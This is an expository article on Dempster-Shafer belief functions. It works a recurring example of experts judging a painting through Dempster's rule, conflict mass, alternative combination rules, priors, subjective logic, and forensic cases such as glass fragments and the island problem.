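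These comparisons are only as good as the judgement behind them. The painting example assumes a 0.9 chance that each expert's method is sound. To estimate that chance for a real expert, someone has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. Shafer accepts this and says we construct probabilities by analogy because we seldom find them ready-made. He thinks Bayesians have to do the same with their priors.

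Pearl describes Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence proves A. On this reading, each set with mass stands for a possible collection of premises, and its mass is the probability that those premises are the right ones. Bel(A) is the total probability of the collections from which A follows. The expert's verdict proves that the painting is genuine if the method is sound, and proves nothing otherwise. The probability of a proof that the painting is genuine is therefore 0.9, and the probability of a proof that it is forged is 0.

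But Pearl doubts that people usually want this quantity. An engineer looking for the fault in a circuit wants to know how probable it is that a given component is faulty. Using the probability that it *must* be faulty, because nothing else could explain the failure, could instead lead to poor decisions about what to test or replace. Pearl found this quantity more useful in planning. The manager of a building project might well ask how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design, rather than how likely it is that someone will choose to make one.

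Shafer answers that people turn to belief functions when they cannot construct a convincing probability for the proposition itself. This fairly describes case A, and a single expert's verdict when there are no records of similar paintings. It is less persuasive for the circuit if the engineer has good failure statistics. Shafer also disliked the word "provability" because it suggests a lasting logical connection. If Betty were reliable, her statement would prove that a tree fell, but only on this occasion. Someone who listened to witnesses like her for a lifetime would not get such a proof 90% of the time, because most of them would be talking about something else.

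Smets's *transferable belief model* assumes no underlying probability. In it, m(A) is the part of a person's belief that supports A and nothing more specific, and Bel(A) is the total justified support for A. Belief is "transferable" because it can move to a more specific claim when the person learns more. Suppose the only male suspects in Smets's murder case are Phil and Tom. The witness's testimony gives 0.7 to the claim that the killer is one of the two, and nothing to either man alone. If Phil turns out to be innocent, the whole 0.7 moves to Tom. Smets converts beliefs into ordinary probabilities only when a person has to bet or make another decision.

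### Zero belief

After the expert calls the painting genuine, Bel(forged) is zero, and all four readings take this to mean "no support". For Shafer, the zero records only that, as it did for the denial of the quarry story. Shafer (2016) says in *Probability judgement* that Betty's testimony, which in this telling gives zero belief to "no limb fell on my car", does not make him sure that one did. For Pearl, the zero means that the evidence has no chance of proving a forgery, and for Smets it means that no part of a person's belief specifically supports one. In Dempster's later version, the probability against "genuine" is zero, and 0.1 remains on "don't know".

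In general, a proposition counts as false when its plausibility is zero, or equivalently when its negation has a belief of 1. A belief of zero need not mean "false", even if belief is treated as a lower bound on an unknown probability, because the true probability could be higher. When all the mass is on single answers, however, belief and plausibility are equal, so a belief of zero does mean "false".

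A referee used this to press Smith on whether belief functions respond to evidence. Before a coin of unknown bias is tossed, a person has no evidence that it will land tails, so her belief in tails is 0. After she sees it land heads, her belief in tails is still 0, although she has gone from complete ignorance to certainty. Smith replied that the evidence was for heads, and that her belief in heads has risen from 0 to 1. The plausibility of tails has also fallen from 1 to 0. Without the plausibility, a value of Bel may therefore not distinguish ignorance from disproof, much as a single probability does not distinguish ignorance from a known chance.

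## What happens when the evidence contradicts itself

The visitor in case B has heard two experts, so her belief function comes from combining two mass functions. As before, the expert who says "genuine" puts 0.9 on {genuine} and 0.1 on the frame. The other puts 0.9 on {forged} and 0.1 on the frame. *Dempster's rule* is the standard way to combine mass functions when the pieces of evidence are independent.

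### Dempster's rule

Take each set that has mass in one mass function and pair it with each set that has mass in the other. Multiply the two masses, and give the product to the set of answers that the pair has in common. If the pair has no answer in common, the product goes to the empty set. The total on the empty set is the *conflict mass*, κ. *Normalisation* then discards the conflict mass and divides every other mass by 1 − κ, so that they sum to 1 again. For any non-empty set A:

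m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − κ), over all pairs B, C whose intersection is A

κ = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all pairs B, C with no answer in common

Denœux illustrates the rule with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness points to Peter or John, and there is a 0.8 chance that the witness was sober. A blond hair points to John or Mary, the two blond suspects, but only if the room had been cleaned before the murder, and there is a 0.6 chance that it had. If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the killer must be John. John therefore gets a mass of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, although neither piece of evidence supports him specifically. If only Mary were blond, a sober witness and a clean room would leave no possible killer, so the same 0.48 would be conflict mass.

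Case B has four pairs:

| | {forged}, 0.9 | Frame, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **{genuine}, 0.9** | Empty set, 0.81 | {genuine}, 0.09 |
| **Frame, 0.1** | {forged}, 0.09 | Frame, 0.01 |

The conflict mass is 0.81. Dividing the other masses by 0.19 gives 0.474 to "genuine", 0.474 to "forged" and 0.053 to the frame.

Normalisation makes sense here because the masses come from chances about the experts' methods. Before the experts spoke, there was a 0.81 chance that both methods were sound. Two sound methods cannot disagree, so their disagreement rules this out. The remaining 0.19 is made up of a 0.18 chance that exactly one method is sound and a 0.01 chance that neither is. Dividing by 0.19 gives an 18 in 19 chance that exactly one is sound, which matches the earlier count of 18 disagreements in 19.

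Once the two methods disagree, they are no longer independent. If the visitor learns that one was sound, she knows the other was not. Denœux points out that this does not violate the rule's independence assumption, because that assumption concerns the random processes before anyone compares their results.

When sources agree, the rule discards nothing. If both experts had said "genuine", it would have put 0.99 on "genuine" and 0.01 on the frame, as Hooper's rule for agreeing witnesses does. The order of combination does not matter, and a third expert with no opinion, represented by a vacuous belief function, would leave the visitor's masses unchanged.

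### The weight of conflict

Shafer's *weight of conflict* is −log(1 − κ), where κ is the conflict mass. It is zero when there is no conflict and grows without limit as κ approaches 1. In case B it is −ln(0.19), or about 1.66. If both methods were certain to be sound and still disagreed, κ would be 1 and the rule would give no answer, because it would require division by zero.

The logarithm is useful because weights of conflict add up as evidence comes in, while conflict masses do not. Suppose a third independent expert, as good as the others, also says "forged". Combining this verdict with the normalised result of case B produces a new conflict mass of 0.474 × 0.9, or about 0.43. Adding this to the earlier 0.81 would give more than 1, which is impossible for a conflict mass. The new conflict has a weight of about 0.56, which brings the total weight to 1.66 + 0.56 = 2.22. Combining all three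 verdicts at once gives the same total weight, from a conflict mass of 0.891. The visitor ends with a mass of about 0.908 on "forged", 0.083 on "genuine" and 0.009 on the frame.

### The three cases compared

| | {genuine} | {forged} | Frame | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: ignorance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B before normalisation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Case B after normalisation | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 |
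| Case C: known chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After normalisation, case B is easy to tell from case A but almost the same as case C, the fair coin, and it gets closer to case C as the experts become more reliable. If each expert's method is sound with probability s, each answer gets mass s/(1 + s) and the frame gets (1 − s)/(1 + s). With s = 0.5, each answer and the frame get one third. With s = 0.99, each answer gets 0.4975 and the frame only 0.005.

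A small change to case C removes its remaining difference from case B. Suppose the visitor hears about the coin toss from a guide who is reliable with probability 18/19. *Discounting* adjusts for an unreliable source by multiplying each of the source's masses by the source's reliability and moving the rest to the frame. (Discounting an unqualified verdict from a source with reliability 0.9 gives each expert's mass function in case B.) Discounting the guide's report gives 0.474 to each answer and 0.053 to the frame. These are exactly the normalised masses of case B, although no sources disagree here.

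The normalised masses do not distinguish a visitor who has heard two experts contradict each other from one who has heard about the coin, although only the first has a reason to ask what went wrong with one of the experts. There is still some justification for treating the two situations alike. In case B, one method is very probably sound, and which one might as well depend on a coin toss. Dempster's rule will also respond to further evidence in the same way in both situations, since it uses only the masses.

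Normalising a belief function, or reducing it to a single probability function, loses information because the result has fewer free numbers. For a yes-or-no question, a probability function has one free number. A normalised belief function has two, because its three masses must sum to 1. If the conflict mass is kept, there are four masses and three free numbers. With three possible answers, the counts are two, six and seven.

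With one number, all three cases look alike. Two numbers are enough to distinguish ignorance from the other cases, because the frame has a mass of 1 in case A and little or none in B and C. A third number, the conflict mass, distinguishes conflicting evidence from known chance, since it is 0.81 in case B and zero in case C, where the coin is the only evidence.

### Keeping the conflict mass

In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (1992) argued for leaving the conflict mass on the empty set. By his account, he gave up normalisation in 1980 after a discussion with the computer scientists Lotfi Zadeh and Ronald Yager. In his model, the mass on the empty set measures how much contradiction a person's evidence contains. The larger it is, the more seriously she should reconsider her sources, though he gives no threshold above which conflict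 becomes unacceptable.

Smets also argues against normalisation from his definition of plausibility. He defines the plausibility of an answer as the most support that further information could give it, so new evidence should never raise it. In case B, the first expert's verdict of "genuine" reduces the plausibility of "forged" to 0.1. When the second expert says "forged", the plausibility stays at 0.1 without normalisation but rises to 0.526 with it. Smets admits that this argument is open to question because it relies on his definition. Someone who sees plausibility as the strength of the case against the opposite answer will not be surprised that it rises when an expert testifies.

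His other argument uses a random device that selects one of two belief functions for a person to hold. She then learns that some answers are impossible. Smets requires that she get the same result whether she averages the two belief functions before or after taking in the news. The only way of dealing with the conflict that satisfies this requirement is to assign none of it to the remaining answers. A Bayesian would reject the requirement, because the news may be evidence about what the device selected. If a coin decides whether a box contains two red balls or one red and one black, drawing a red ball raises the probability of two reds from 1/2 to 2/3, so the coin's original odds are no longer the right weights for averaging.

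Conflict may also mean that the frame is wrong. Smets allows for answers that a person did not think to list. If a master began the painting, a forger finished it, and each expert examined a different part, both methods could be sound. The visitor cannot tell from the conflict mass of 0.81 whether to doubt the experts or her list of answers, but it gives her a reason to check both.

Keeping the conflict mass also has a drawback. Dezert and Smarandache object in *Non Bayesian Conditioning and Deconditioning* that the empty set soon absorbs nearly all the belief. Suppose ten more independent experts say "genuine", so that eleven now contradict one. Before normalisation, "genuine" has a mass of only 0.1 and the empty set has 0.9, because the one dissenting verdict still conflicts with all the others. After normalisation, the belief in "genuine" is almost 1. Anyone who keeps the conflict mass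 therefore still has to look at how the remaining mass is divided among the answers.

Conflict mass can arise even when sources agree. Suppose two independent mass functions each give 0.5 to "genuine" and 0.5 to "forged". They are identical, but combining them with Dempster's rule produces a conflict mass of 0.5, because half of the combined mass falls on pairs that match "genuine" with "forged". Conflict mass therefore includes contradiction already present within each source, and an analyst who wants to confirm that experts disagree has to check their original mass functions.

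### Moving the conflict elsewhere

Other rules keep the empty set at zero but reassign the conflict mass instead of discarding it. Yager's rule moves it to the frame, on the reasoning that we learn nothing from contradictory testimony. In case B, "genuine" and "forged" keep 0.09 each, and the frame gets 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a more selective rule. When two sets have no answer in common, it assigns the product of their masses to their union, because at least one of the sources should be right. If one doctor says "measles or rubella" and another says "scarlet fever", the rule assigns the conflicting mass to the set of those three diseases rather than to the whole frame. For the painting, the union of {genuine} and {forged} is the whole frame, so this rule gives the same masses as Yager's.

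The *disjunctive rule* takes the union of every pair of sets, whether or not they conflict. Denœux explains that it assumes only that at least one source is reliable, and suggests that it may be preferable when the conflict is heavy. In case B every union is the frame, so the frame gets a mass of 1 and the result is the vacuous belief function. This is the same belief function the visitor had in case A, even though two experts have examined the painting.

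*Proportional conflict redistribution*, which Dezert and the mathematician Florentin Smarandache developed, returns each piece of conflict to the sets that caused it, in proportion to their original masses. The experts' masses are both 0.9, so each answer gets half of the 0.81 and ends up with 0.495, leaving 0.01 on the frame. If the second expert had put only 0.6 on "forged", the conflict mass would have been 0.54, with 0.324 going to "genuine" and 0.216 to "forged".

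| Rule | {genuine} | {forged} | Frame | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster, with normalisation | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Smets, without normalisation | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Yager | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |

Dempster's rule and proportional redistribution make conflicting evidence look like known chance. The rules of Yager and of Dubois and Prade make it look like near-ignorance, and the disjunctive rule turns it into total ignorance. Only the unnormalised masses differ clearly from both case A and case C. This is again because a rule that leaves no mass on the empty set has to represent conflict with the same two free numbers that represent ignorance and chance.

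Yager's rule and the Dubois-Prade rule can also depend on the order in which the evidence is combined. In the example of the three experts, one says "genuine" and two say "forged". If the visitor uses Yager's rule to combine the two opposing verdicts first and then adds the other "forged", her belief in "forged" is 0.828. If she combines the two "forged" verdicts first and then adds "genuine", it is 0.099, because nearly all the support for "forged" becomes conflict in the last step. Denœux's remedy for the Dubois-Prade rule is to combine all the evidence at once, which requires keeping every original mass function. Here that also gives 0.099, although two of three equally good experts say "forged". Proportional redistribution can also depend on the order, unlike Dempster's rule.

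Recent proposals try to adjust how much of the conflict becomes ignorance. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) covers systems that look up text passages, which may contradict each other, before a language model answers a question. Its rule moves a share λ of the conflict mass to the frame and scales up the masses of the single answers so that all the masses sum to 1. Setting λ to 1 gives Yager's rule. In case B, setting λ to 0.5 would leave 0.415 on the frame and about 0.29 on each answer. The resulting uncertainty score determines whether the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

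On ambiguous questions in the CRAG benchmark, Hossain and colleagues estimated that 34.8% of their system's answers contained made-up claims, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system. Their system also resolved 51.2% of conflicts, while the earlier one resolved 35.2%. This suggests that preserving some of the conflict as uncertainty can be useful in practice. But a large mass on the frame can still mean either that the passages contradict each other or that none of them answers the question. The language model has to infer which from the evidence summary it receives with the score.

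*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) assigns the conflict to predefined groups of targets instead of the frame. This is meant to give a more definite conclusion when the evidence clearly supports a group but not any one member of it. It would not help the visitor, because with only two answers, the smallest group that contains both is the frame itself.

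### Zadeh's two doctors

Much of this search for other rules goes back to an example by Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, who stated his objections to Dempster's rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) and elsewhere. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. All the mass is on single diseases, so the doctors' evidence is compatible only on the tumour, where the product of their masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Normalisation removes the conflict by dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

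*An Introduction to the DSm Theory* points out that the rule makes the shared diagnosis certain whatever positive mass each doctor gives it. If both doctors had given the tumour one half, or one in a million, the result would still have been 1, which critics of the rule find absurd.

However, a Bayesian analysis with the same zeros gives the same result. Suppose the three diseases are equally probable at first. The first doctor's findings are 99 times as probable with meningitis as with a tumour, and impossible with concussion. The second doctor's findings are 99 times as probable with concussion as with a tumour, and impossible with meningitis. Together, the findings rule out both concussion and meningitis, so the patient must have a tumour. *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* (Xu, Yang and Wang, 2025) proves more generally that when every piece of evidence puts all its mass on single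 answers, Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule, provided that the prior enters only once. It attributes the strange result to the assumption that both doctors are fully reliable.

Real doctors are not fully reliable, and discounting can take this into account. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.9, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for the frame. The second doctor's change in the same way, with concussion in place of meningitis. Dempster's rule now gives about 0.469 to meningitis, 0.469 to concussion, 0.010 to a tumour and 0.053 to the frame. This is nearly the same as case B, with a small extra share for the tumour. Even if each doctor is 99% reliable, the mass on the tumour is only about 0.015.

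R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a similar repair, following a reply to Zadeh by Rolf Haenni, and gets probabilities of about 0.495 for each doctor's main diagnosis and 0.01 for the tumour. Defenders of proportional redistribution object in *DSmT* that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original open. Haenni did modify it, but the original already has the Bayesian answer above. A tumour is the right conclusion if the doctors really have excluded each other's main diagnosis; otherwise the zeros are wrong. A doctor who says "meningitis, or possibly a tumour" probably does not mean that concussion is impossible, so assigning it a zero adds a claim the doctor did not make.

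Xu and colleagues also discuss a less famous example, by Jean Dezert and Albena Tchamova, in which one source has no effect. Suppose a picture is genuine, a copy or a new invention in the painter's style. One expert puts 0.6 on "genuine", 0.3 on "copy" and 0.1 on "genuine or copy". Another puts 0.8 on "invention", 0.1 on "genuine or copy" and 0.1 on the frame. The conflict mass is 0.8, but the normalised result is exactly the first expert's mass function. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* calls this dictatorial. Xu and colleagues reply that the first expert has ruled out an invention and the second does not favour either of the other two answers, so the first expert's numbers should stand if both experts are fully reliable. As with the doctors, the question is whether an invention should have been ruled out so completely.

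These replies defend the arithmetic of normalisation, but the normalised belief still doesn't show how much the evidence conflicted. Two doctors who were both certain of a tumour would produce a belief of 1 with no conflict, while Zadeh's doctors produce the same belief with a weight of conflict of about 9.2. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, reports the view that problems with Dempster's rule often come from poor modelling, and that people should respond to a large conflict by finding its origin and revising their assumptions. To do that, they need to know how large the conflict was before normalisation removed it.

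The right response to conflict may also depend on what someone wants to avoid. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, compare two cars whose sensors report both a motorbike and a pedestrian. A self-driving car should perhaps take every sign of a pedestrian seriously, even a contradicted one. A car that only warns its driver may do better to ignore contradicted evidence, since too many false alarms are distracting. Their model lets the user set the standard for accepting evidence before calculating degrees of belief. If the standard accepted only evidence consistent with all the rest, neither verdict in case B would count, and the visitor would again have no belief in either answer.

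### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule multiplies masses because it treats the sources as independent. Denœux describes the general requirement as not counting any elementary item of evidence twice. Separate random samples from a population meet this requirement, but Dempster said that the opinions of people with overlapping experience don't. This is a problem when combining the opinions of art experts who have studied the same pictures and read the same catalogues.

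Suppose the third verdict of "forged" comes from an assistant who copied the second expert's report. The visitor has learned nothing new, so her belief in "forged" should stay at 0.474. If she treats the assistant as independent, her belief rises to 0.908, and she mistakes a tie between two experts for strong evidence of forgery.

Double counting can also produce a tie where there should be none. Smets describes three witnesses whose testimony reaches a person through two intermediaries. One intermediary has combined the first and second witnesses, and the other the second and third. Suppose the first and third witnesses say "genuine" and the second says "forged", each with a mass of 0.9. Counting each testimony once gives "genuine" a mass of 0.908. But both intermediaries report an even split, 0.474 against 0.474, and combining their reports gives each answer 0.4975. The second witness's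 testimony cancels out the other two because it has been counted twice. The final numbers look like a known even chance, so the person can't detect the mistake from them.

Denœux's *cautious rule* is designed for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. Under this rule, combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged, so two verdicts of "genuine" with a mass of 0.9 each give 0.9 instead of 0.99. The result is the same even when the two experts really are independent, so their agreement adds no support. The cautious rule doesn't reduce the conflict in case B. The experts support different answers, so there is no shared support to count only once, and the conflict mass is still 0.81.

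Yet case B also depends on the two methods being independent. Each method could still have a 0.9 chance of being sound, but the two could succeed or fail together, perhaps because both experts rely on the same reference collection. The experts' disagreement would then mean that neither method is sound, so their verdicts would provide no evidence. Normalisation would put all the mass on the frame, as in case A.

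At the other extreme, suppose the methods never fail together. Then both are sound with probability 0.8, and each is the only sound one with probability 0.1. Given the disagreement, exactly one must be sound, so normalisation gives 0.5 to each answer and nothing to the frame, as in case C. The same two verdicts from equally reliable experts can therefore represent either total ignorance or known chance, depending on how their errors are related. Independence gives a result close to known chance. The conflict mass changes little across these cases, staying between 0.8 and 0.9.

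In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Marco Cattaneo generalised Dempster's rule to cover any such connection between two sources, including independence. He also proposed choosing the connection that produces the least conflict. For the painting, that means assuming that the experts' methods never fail together, which gives exactly the masses of a fair coin. The visitor would need to know something about the methods to justify that assumption. Denœux notes that people can rarely specify the dependence between two sources in practice, and that finding the least informative assumption to use instead is still a research problem.

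## How a prior probability hides the difference

Suppose the visitor starts with a prior of 0.7 for "genuine", perhaps because the gallery has a good reputation. In case A she learns nothing more, so her probability stays at 0.7. In case B the first expert's verdict multiplies her odds of 7 to 3 by 19, which raises her probability to about 0.98. The second verdict divides her odds by 19, returning her probability to 0.7.

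In case A the visitor has only her prior of 0.7, while in case B she has also heard two strong pieces of evidence that cancel, leaving her at 0.7. The product of the likelihood ratios is 1 whether she has heard no experts, two who disagree or twenty who split evenly. A sceptic with a prior of 7/64, or about 0.11, would also reach exactly 0.7 after a single verdict of "genuine".

The problem remains even if the report leaves out the prior. In many courts, forensic experts report only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the judge or jury. An expert who combined all the evidence on the painting into one ratio would report 1 in both cases. The two cases look different only if the report lists the ratios 19 and 1/19 separately.

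### Adding a prior to a belief function

A prior can hide the difference between belief functions too. Suppose the visitor writes her prior as a mass function with 0.7 on {genuine}, 0.3 on {forged} and nothing on the frame, and combines it with the other evidence by Dempster's rule. In case A the other evidence is vacuous, so the prior's masses do not change. In case B the experts' combined masses before normalisation are 0.09 on each answer, 0.01 on the frame and 0.81 on the empty set. The prior's 0.7 on "genuine" is compatible only with the experts' 0.09 on "genuine" and 0.01 on the frame, which gives 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. "Forged" gets 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. Normalising these masses gives 0.7 and 0.3, the same as in case A.

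| | {genuine} | {forged} | Frame | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A with the prior | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B with the prior, before normalisation | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Case B with the prior, after normalisation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Only the conflict mass still differs between the two cases, and normalisation removes it. Without the prior, the visitor could tell the cases apart even after normalisation, because the frame had a mass of 1 in case A and 0.053 in case B.

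This happens with any additive prior, on any frame. An additive belief function has all its mass on single answers. The intersection of a single answer with another set is either that answer or empty, so the combined mass can only go to single answers or to the empty set. After normalisation the result is therefore additive too, however much ignorance the other evidence contained. If p is the prior and Pl is the plausibility from the other evidence, the combined mass on an answer x is:

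m(x) = p(x) × Pl(x) / Σ p(y) × Pl(y), over all answers y

The plausibilities thus act as likelihoods do in Bayes' rule. In both case A and case B, "genuine" and "forged" are equally plausible, so the plausibilities cancel.

The two rules do not always give the same number. After the first expert's verdict alone, Bayes' rule gives 0.98 and Dempster's rule gives 0.96. Dempster's rule uses the plausibilities of the two answers, 1 and 0.1, which have a ratio of 10, while the likelihoods in Bayes' rule have a ratio of 19. Bayes' rule takes into account that an unsound method would have produced the verdict "genuine" only half the time, whereas the expert's mass function leaves the whole 0.1 on the frame. In case B the two verdicts are equally strong, so they cancel under either rule.

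In case C, if the visitor learns that a fair coin decided which picture to hang, she should drop her prior and say 0.5. Combining the prior with the coin's masses by Dempster's rule would again give 0.7, because the rule would treat the coin as further evidence that favours neither side. Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, use a similar example to reject the rule altogether. Past tosses of a coin suggest a 60% chance of heads, and so does a study of its shape. Dempster's rule combines the two into a 69% chance, although both sources agreed on 60%. A defender of the rule can answer that the two studies estimate the same chance, so the second largely repeats the first and is not independent evidence about the next toss. On either view, someone who already has a distribution for the answer cannot simply multiply it by another.

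A visitor who does not fully trust her prior can discount it by moving half of its mass to the frame. In case A, she then has 0.35 on "genuine", 0.15 on "forged" and 0.5 on the frame. In case B, she ends with about 0.55 on "genuine", 0.41 on "forged" and 0.03 on the frame, so her masses again differ between the two cases.

### Subjective logic

Another way to avoid the problem is to write the prior down separately. *Subjective logic* does this with a notation that Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, built partly on Dempster-Shafer theory. An "opinion" about a proposition has four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. For "genuine", the first three are the masses on {genuine}, {forged} and the frame, which sum to 1. The base rate is the person's prior. A single probability follows from the formula:

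P = b + a × u

In a tutorial example from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016), the belief is 0.4, the disbelief 0.2, the uncertainty 0.4 and the base rate 0.9. The probability is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, of which 0.36 comes from the base rate. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) applies the same formula to hand-labelled data. Each possible label has its own belief and base rate, and a single uncertainty covers them all.

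Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, retell an example of Shafer's that illustrates the role of the base rate. Fred, who speaks carefully and accurately 80% of the time, says that the streets are not icy. Like the single expert's verdict, his statement leaves some mass on the frame, in this case 0.2. Subjective logic keeps this 0.2 separate and uses the base rate to divide it only when someone needs a single probability. With a base rate of one half, the probability of "not icy" is 0.9.

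The three cases look like this with a base rate of 0.7 for "genuine":

| | b | d | u | a | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Case B | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Case C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

In case B the formula gives 0.51, whereas Bayes' rule gave 0.7, because the formula applies the base rate only to the uncertainty, which is small once two experts have given evidence. Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* explains opinions by comparing them to draws from an urn. Someone who has drawn seven red balls and one black one has a belief of 0.7 in red, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and the base rate counts as two more draws. The masses in case B correspond to 18 red balls and 18 black ones, so the base rate has little effect.

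This is reasonable for estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn. The experts, however, disagree about a single painting rather than sampling a population of them, and the prior bears on which expert is right. If exactly one method is sound and the prior for "genuine" is 0.7, there is a 0.7 chance that the sound method gave that verdict. The formula instead splits this mass evenly. Subjective logic therefore keeps the prior visible, but P = b + a × u does not replace Bayes' rule. With a base rate of one half, the formula also fails to distinguish the three cases, since P is 0.5 in each.

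### Glass on a suspect's clothing

A prior can also make ignorance look like strong evidence. In *Lindley's Paradox* (1982), Shafer examined a case in which police find a fragment of glass on a burglary suspect and want to know whether it came from the broken window. They compare refractive indices, which measure how strongly glass bends light. The window's index is 1.518458. The fragment's measured index is 1.518472, with a standard error of 0.0000219, so the two differ by only 0.64 standard errors.

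The Bayesian calculation compares the probability of this measurement if the fragment came from the window with its probability if the fragment came from some other glass. For the second probability, Shafer used a survey of 939 pieces of window glass that fire brigades in England and Wales had collected. About 3% had an index between 1.518 and 1.519. If the indices are spread evenly within that range, the measurement is about 500 times as probable if the fragment came from the window.

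The paradox appears when the measurement fits less well, as it would if it were three standard errors from the window's index. A standard significance test would then reject the match, because measurement error produces a gap that large only about 0.3% of the time. The same Bayesian calculation would still favour the match by nearly 7 to 1. If the indices of other glass were spread over a range ten times as wide, it would favour the match by about 67 to 1. Harold Jeffreys studied this disagreement between the two methods in the 1930s, and it became known as Lindley's paradox after the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley.

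A thinly spread, or *diffuse*, prior gives every narrow range of values a low probability, including the range around the measurement. The calculation therefore treats it as very unlikely that some other glass would have an index in that range. This is sound if the spread reflects real frequencies. But a diffuse prior is also the usual way to express ignorance. The less someone knows about other glass, the more thinly she spreads the prior, and the stronger the case against the suspect appears.

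Even the survey data could not fully justify the odds. Another survey examined 551 fragments from 100 men's suits at a dry cleaner's. More than 10% of the indices lay between 1.518 and 1.519, which would reduce the odds from 500 to 1 to less than 150 to 1. One suit supplied 166 of the fragments. The window survey had only about 28 specimens in that range, too few to show whether the indices cluster at the fifth decimal place. Shafer thought they might, because modern factories produce large batches of nearly identical glass.

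Switching to belief functions does not remove the paradox by itself. When Shafer took the frequency distribution at face value, the belief that the fragment came from the window approached 1 as the distribution became more diffuse, however far the measurement was from the window's index. His remedy was to discount the distribution by a share α. If q is the probability of a measurement error at least as large as the observed gap, the belief in a match then approaches:

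(1 − α)q / (α + (1 − α)q)

With α = 0.1, the belief is about 0.82 when the gap is 0.64 standard errors, as it actually is, and about 0.02 when the gap is three standard errors. A modest doubt about the survey is enough to make the belief function respond to a poor fit.

In a published comment, Lindley replied that the strength of the evidence behind a probability is "immaterial". He argued, as Savage had about Popper's coin, that the choice between an urn known to be half red and an urn of unknown mixture can matter when a prize depends on two draws, but not when it depends on one. This is correct once the probability is settled, but the two surveys give different values for it.

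Bayesians can also reduce the odds without discounting, by using a prior that allows for factories producing large batches of glass with the same index. The broken window is a sample of the glass in circulation. If there are such batches, the window probably came from one of them, so other glass with its index is probably common, which makes an accidental match more probable.

### The island problem

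The prior in the island problem concerns guilt itself, whereas in the glass case it described the evidence expected from other sources. Someone on an island with N + 1 inhabitants has committed a crime and left a DNA profile that each inhabitant has with probability p, independently of the others. The police pick an inhabitant at random and find that he has the profile. The usual Bayesian solution gives everyone the same prior probability of guilt, 1/(N + 1), so the probability that this man is guilty becomes 1/(1 + Np).

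Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions*, object that an equal prior assigns a probability of guilt to each inhabitant when the only information is about the group. They give a belief of 1 to "one of the islanders did it" and 0 to the guilt of each individual. They use Dempster's rule only in its special case for learning a fact, in which each mass moves to the answers still possible and the masses are then scaled up to total 1. The belief in the man's guilt is then (1 − p)^N, the probability that none of the other N inhabitants has the profile, in which case he must be the culprit. If anyone else has it, the mass goes to the whole group of people with the profile.

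With 101 inhabitants and a profile that one person in 100 has, the belief is 0.37 and the Bayesian probability is 0.5. With only two suspects and a profile frequency of one in 10, they are much closer, at 0.90 and 0.91. With 1,001 inhabitants and a frequency of one in 100, they are about 0.00004 and 0.09. The belief is so low in the last case because someone else on the island almost certainly has the profile too. The matching suspect's guilt remains fully plausible in all three cases.

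The belief and the Bayesian probability also depend on how the police found the man. Suppose they tested people in random order until they found one with the profile, and recorded only his name. With 101 inhabitants, the belief rises to 0.58 and the Bayesian probability to 0.63. The belief is now the probability that exactly one person has the profile, given that at least one does.

When Kerkvliet and Meester start from an equal prior for each inhabitant, their method gives the usual Bayesian answers. They take this as evidence that an equal prior and ignorance are different starting points. They concede that their numbers are less impressive than the Bayesian ones, but argue that a defence lawyer would find them harder to attack because they do not rest on an unsupported prior. Their result still depends on the choice of population, though. If the court decides the culprit could have come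 from a group of 1,001 people instead of 101, the belief that the suspect is guilty falls from 0.37 to almost nothing.

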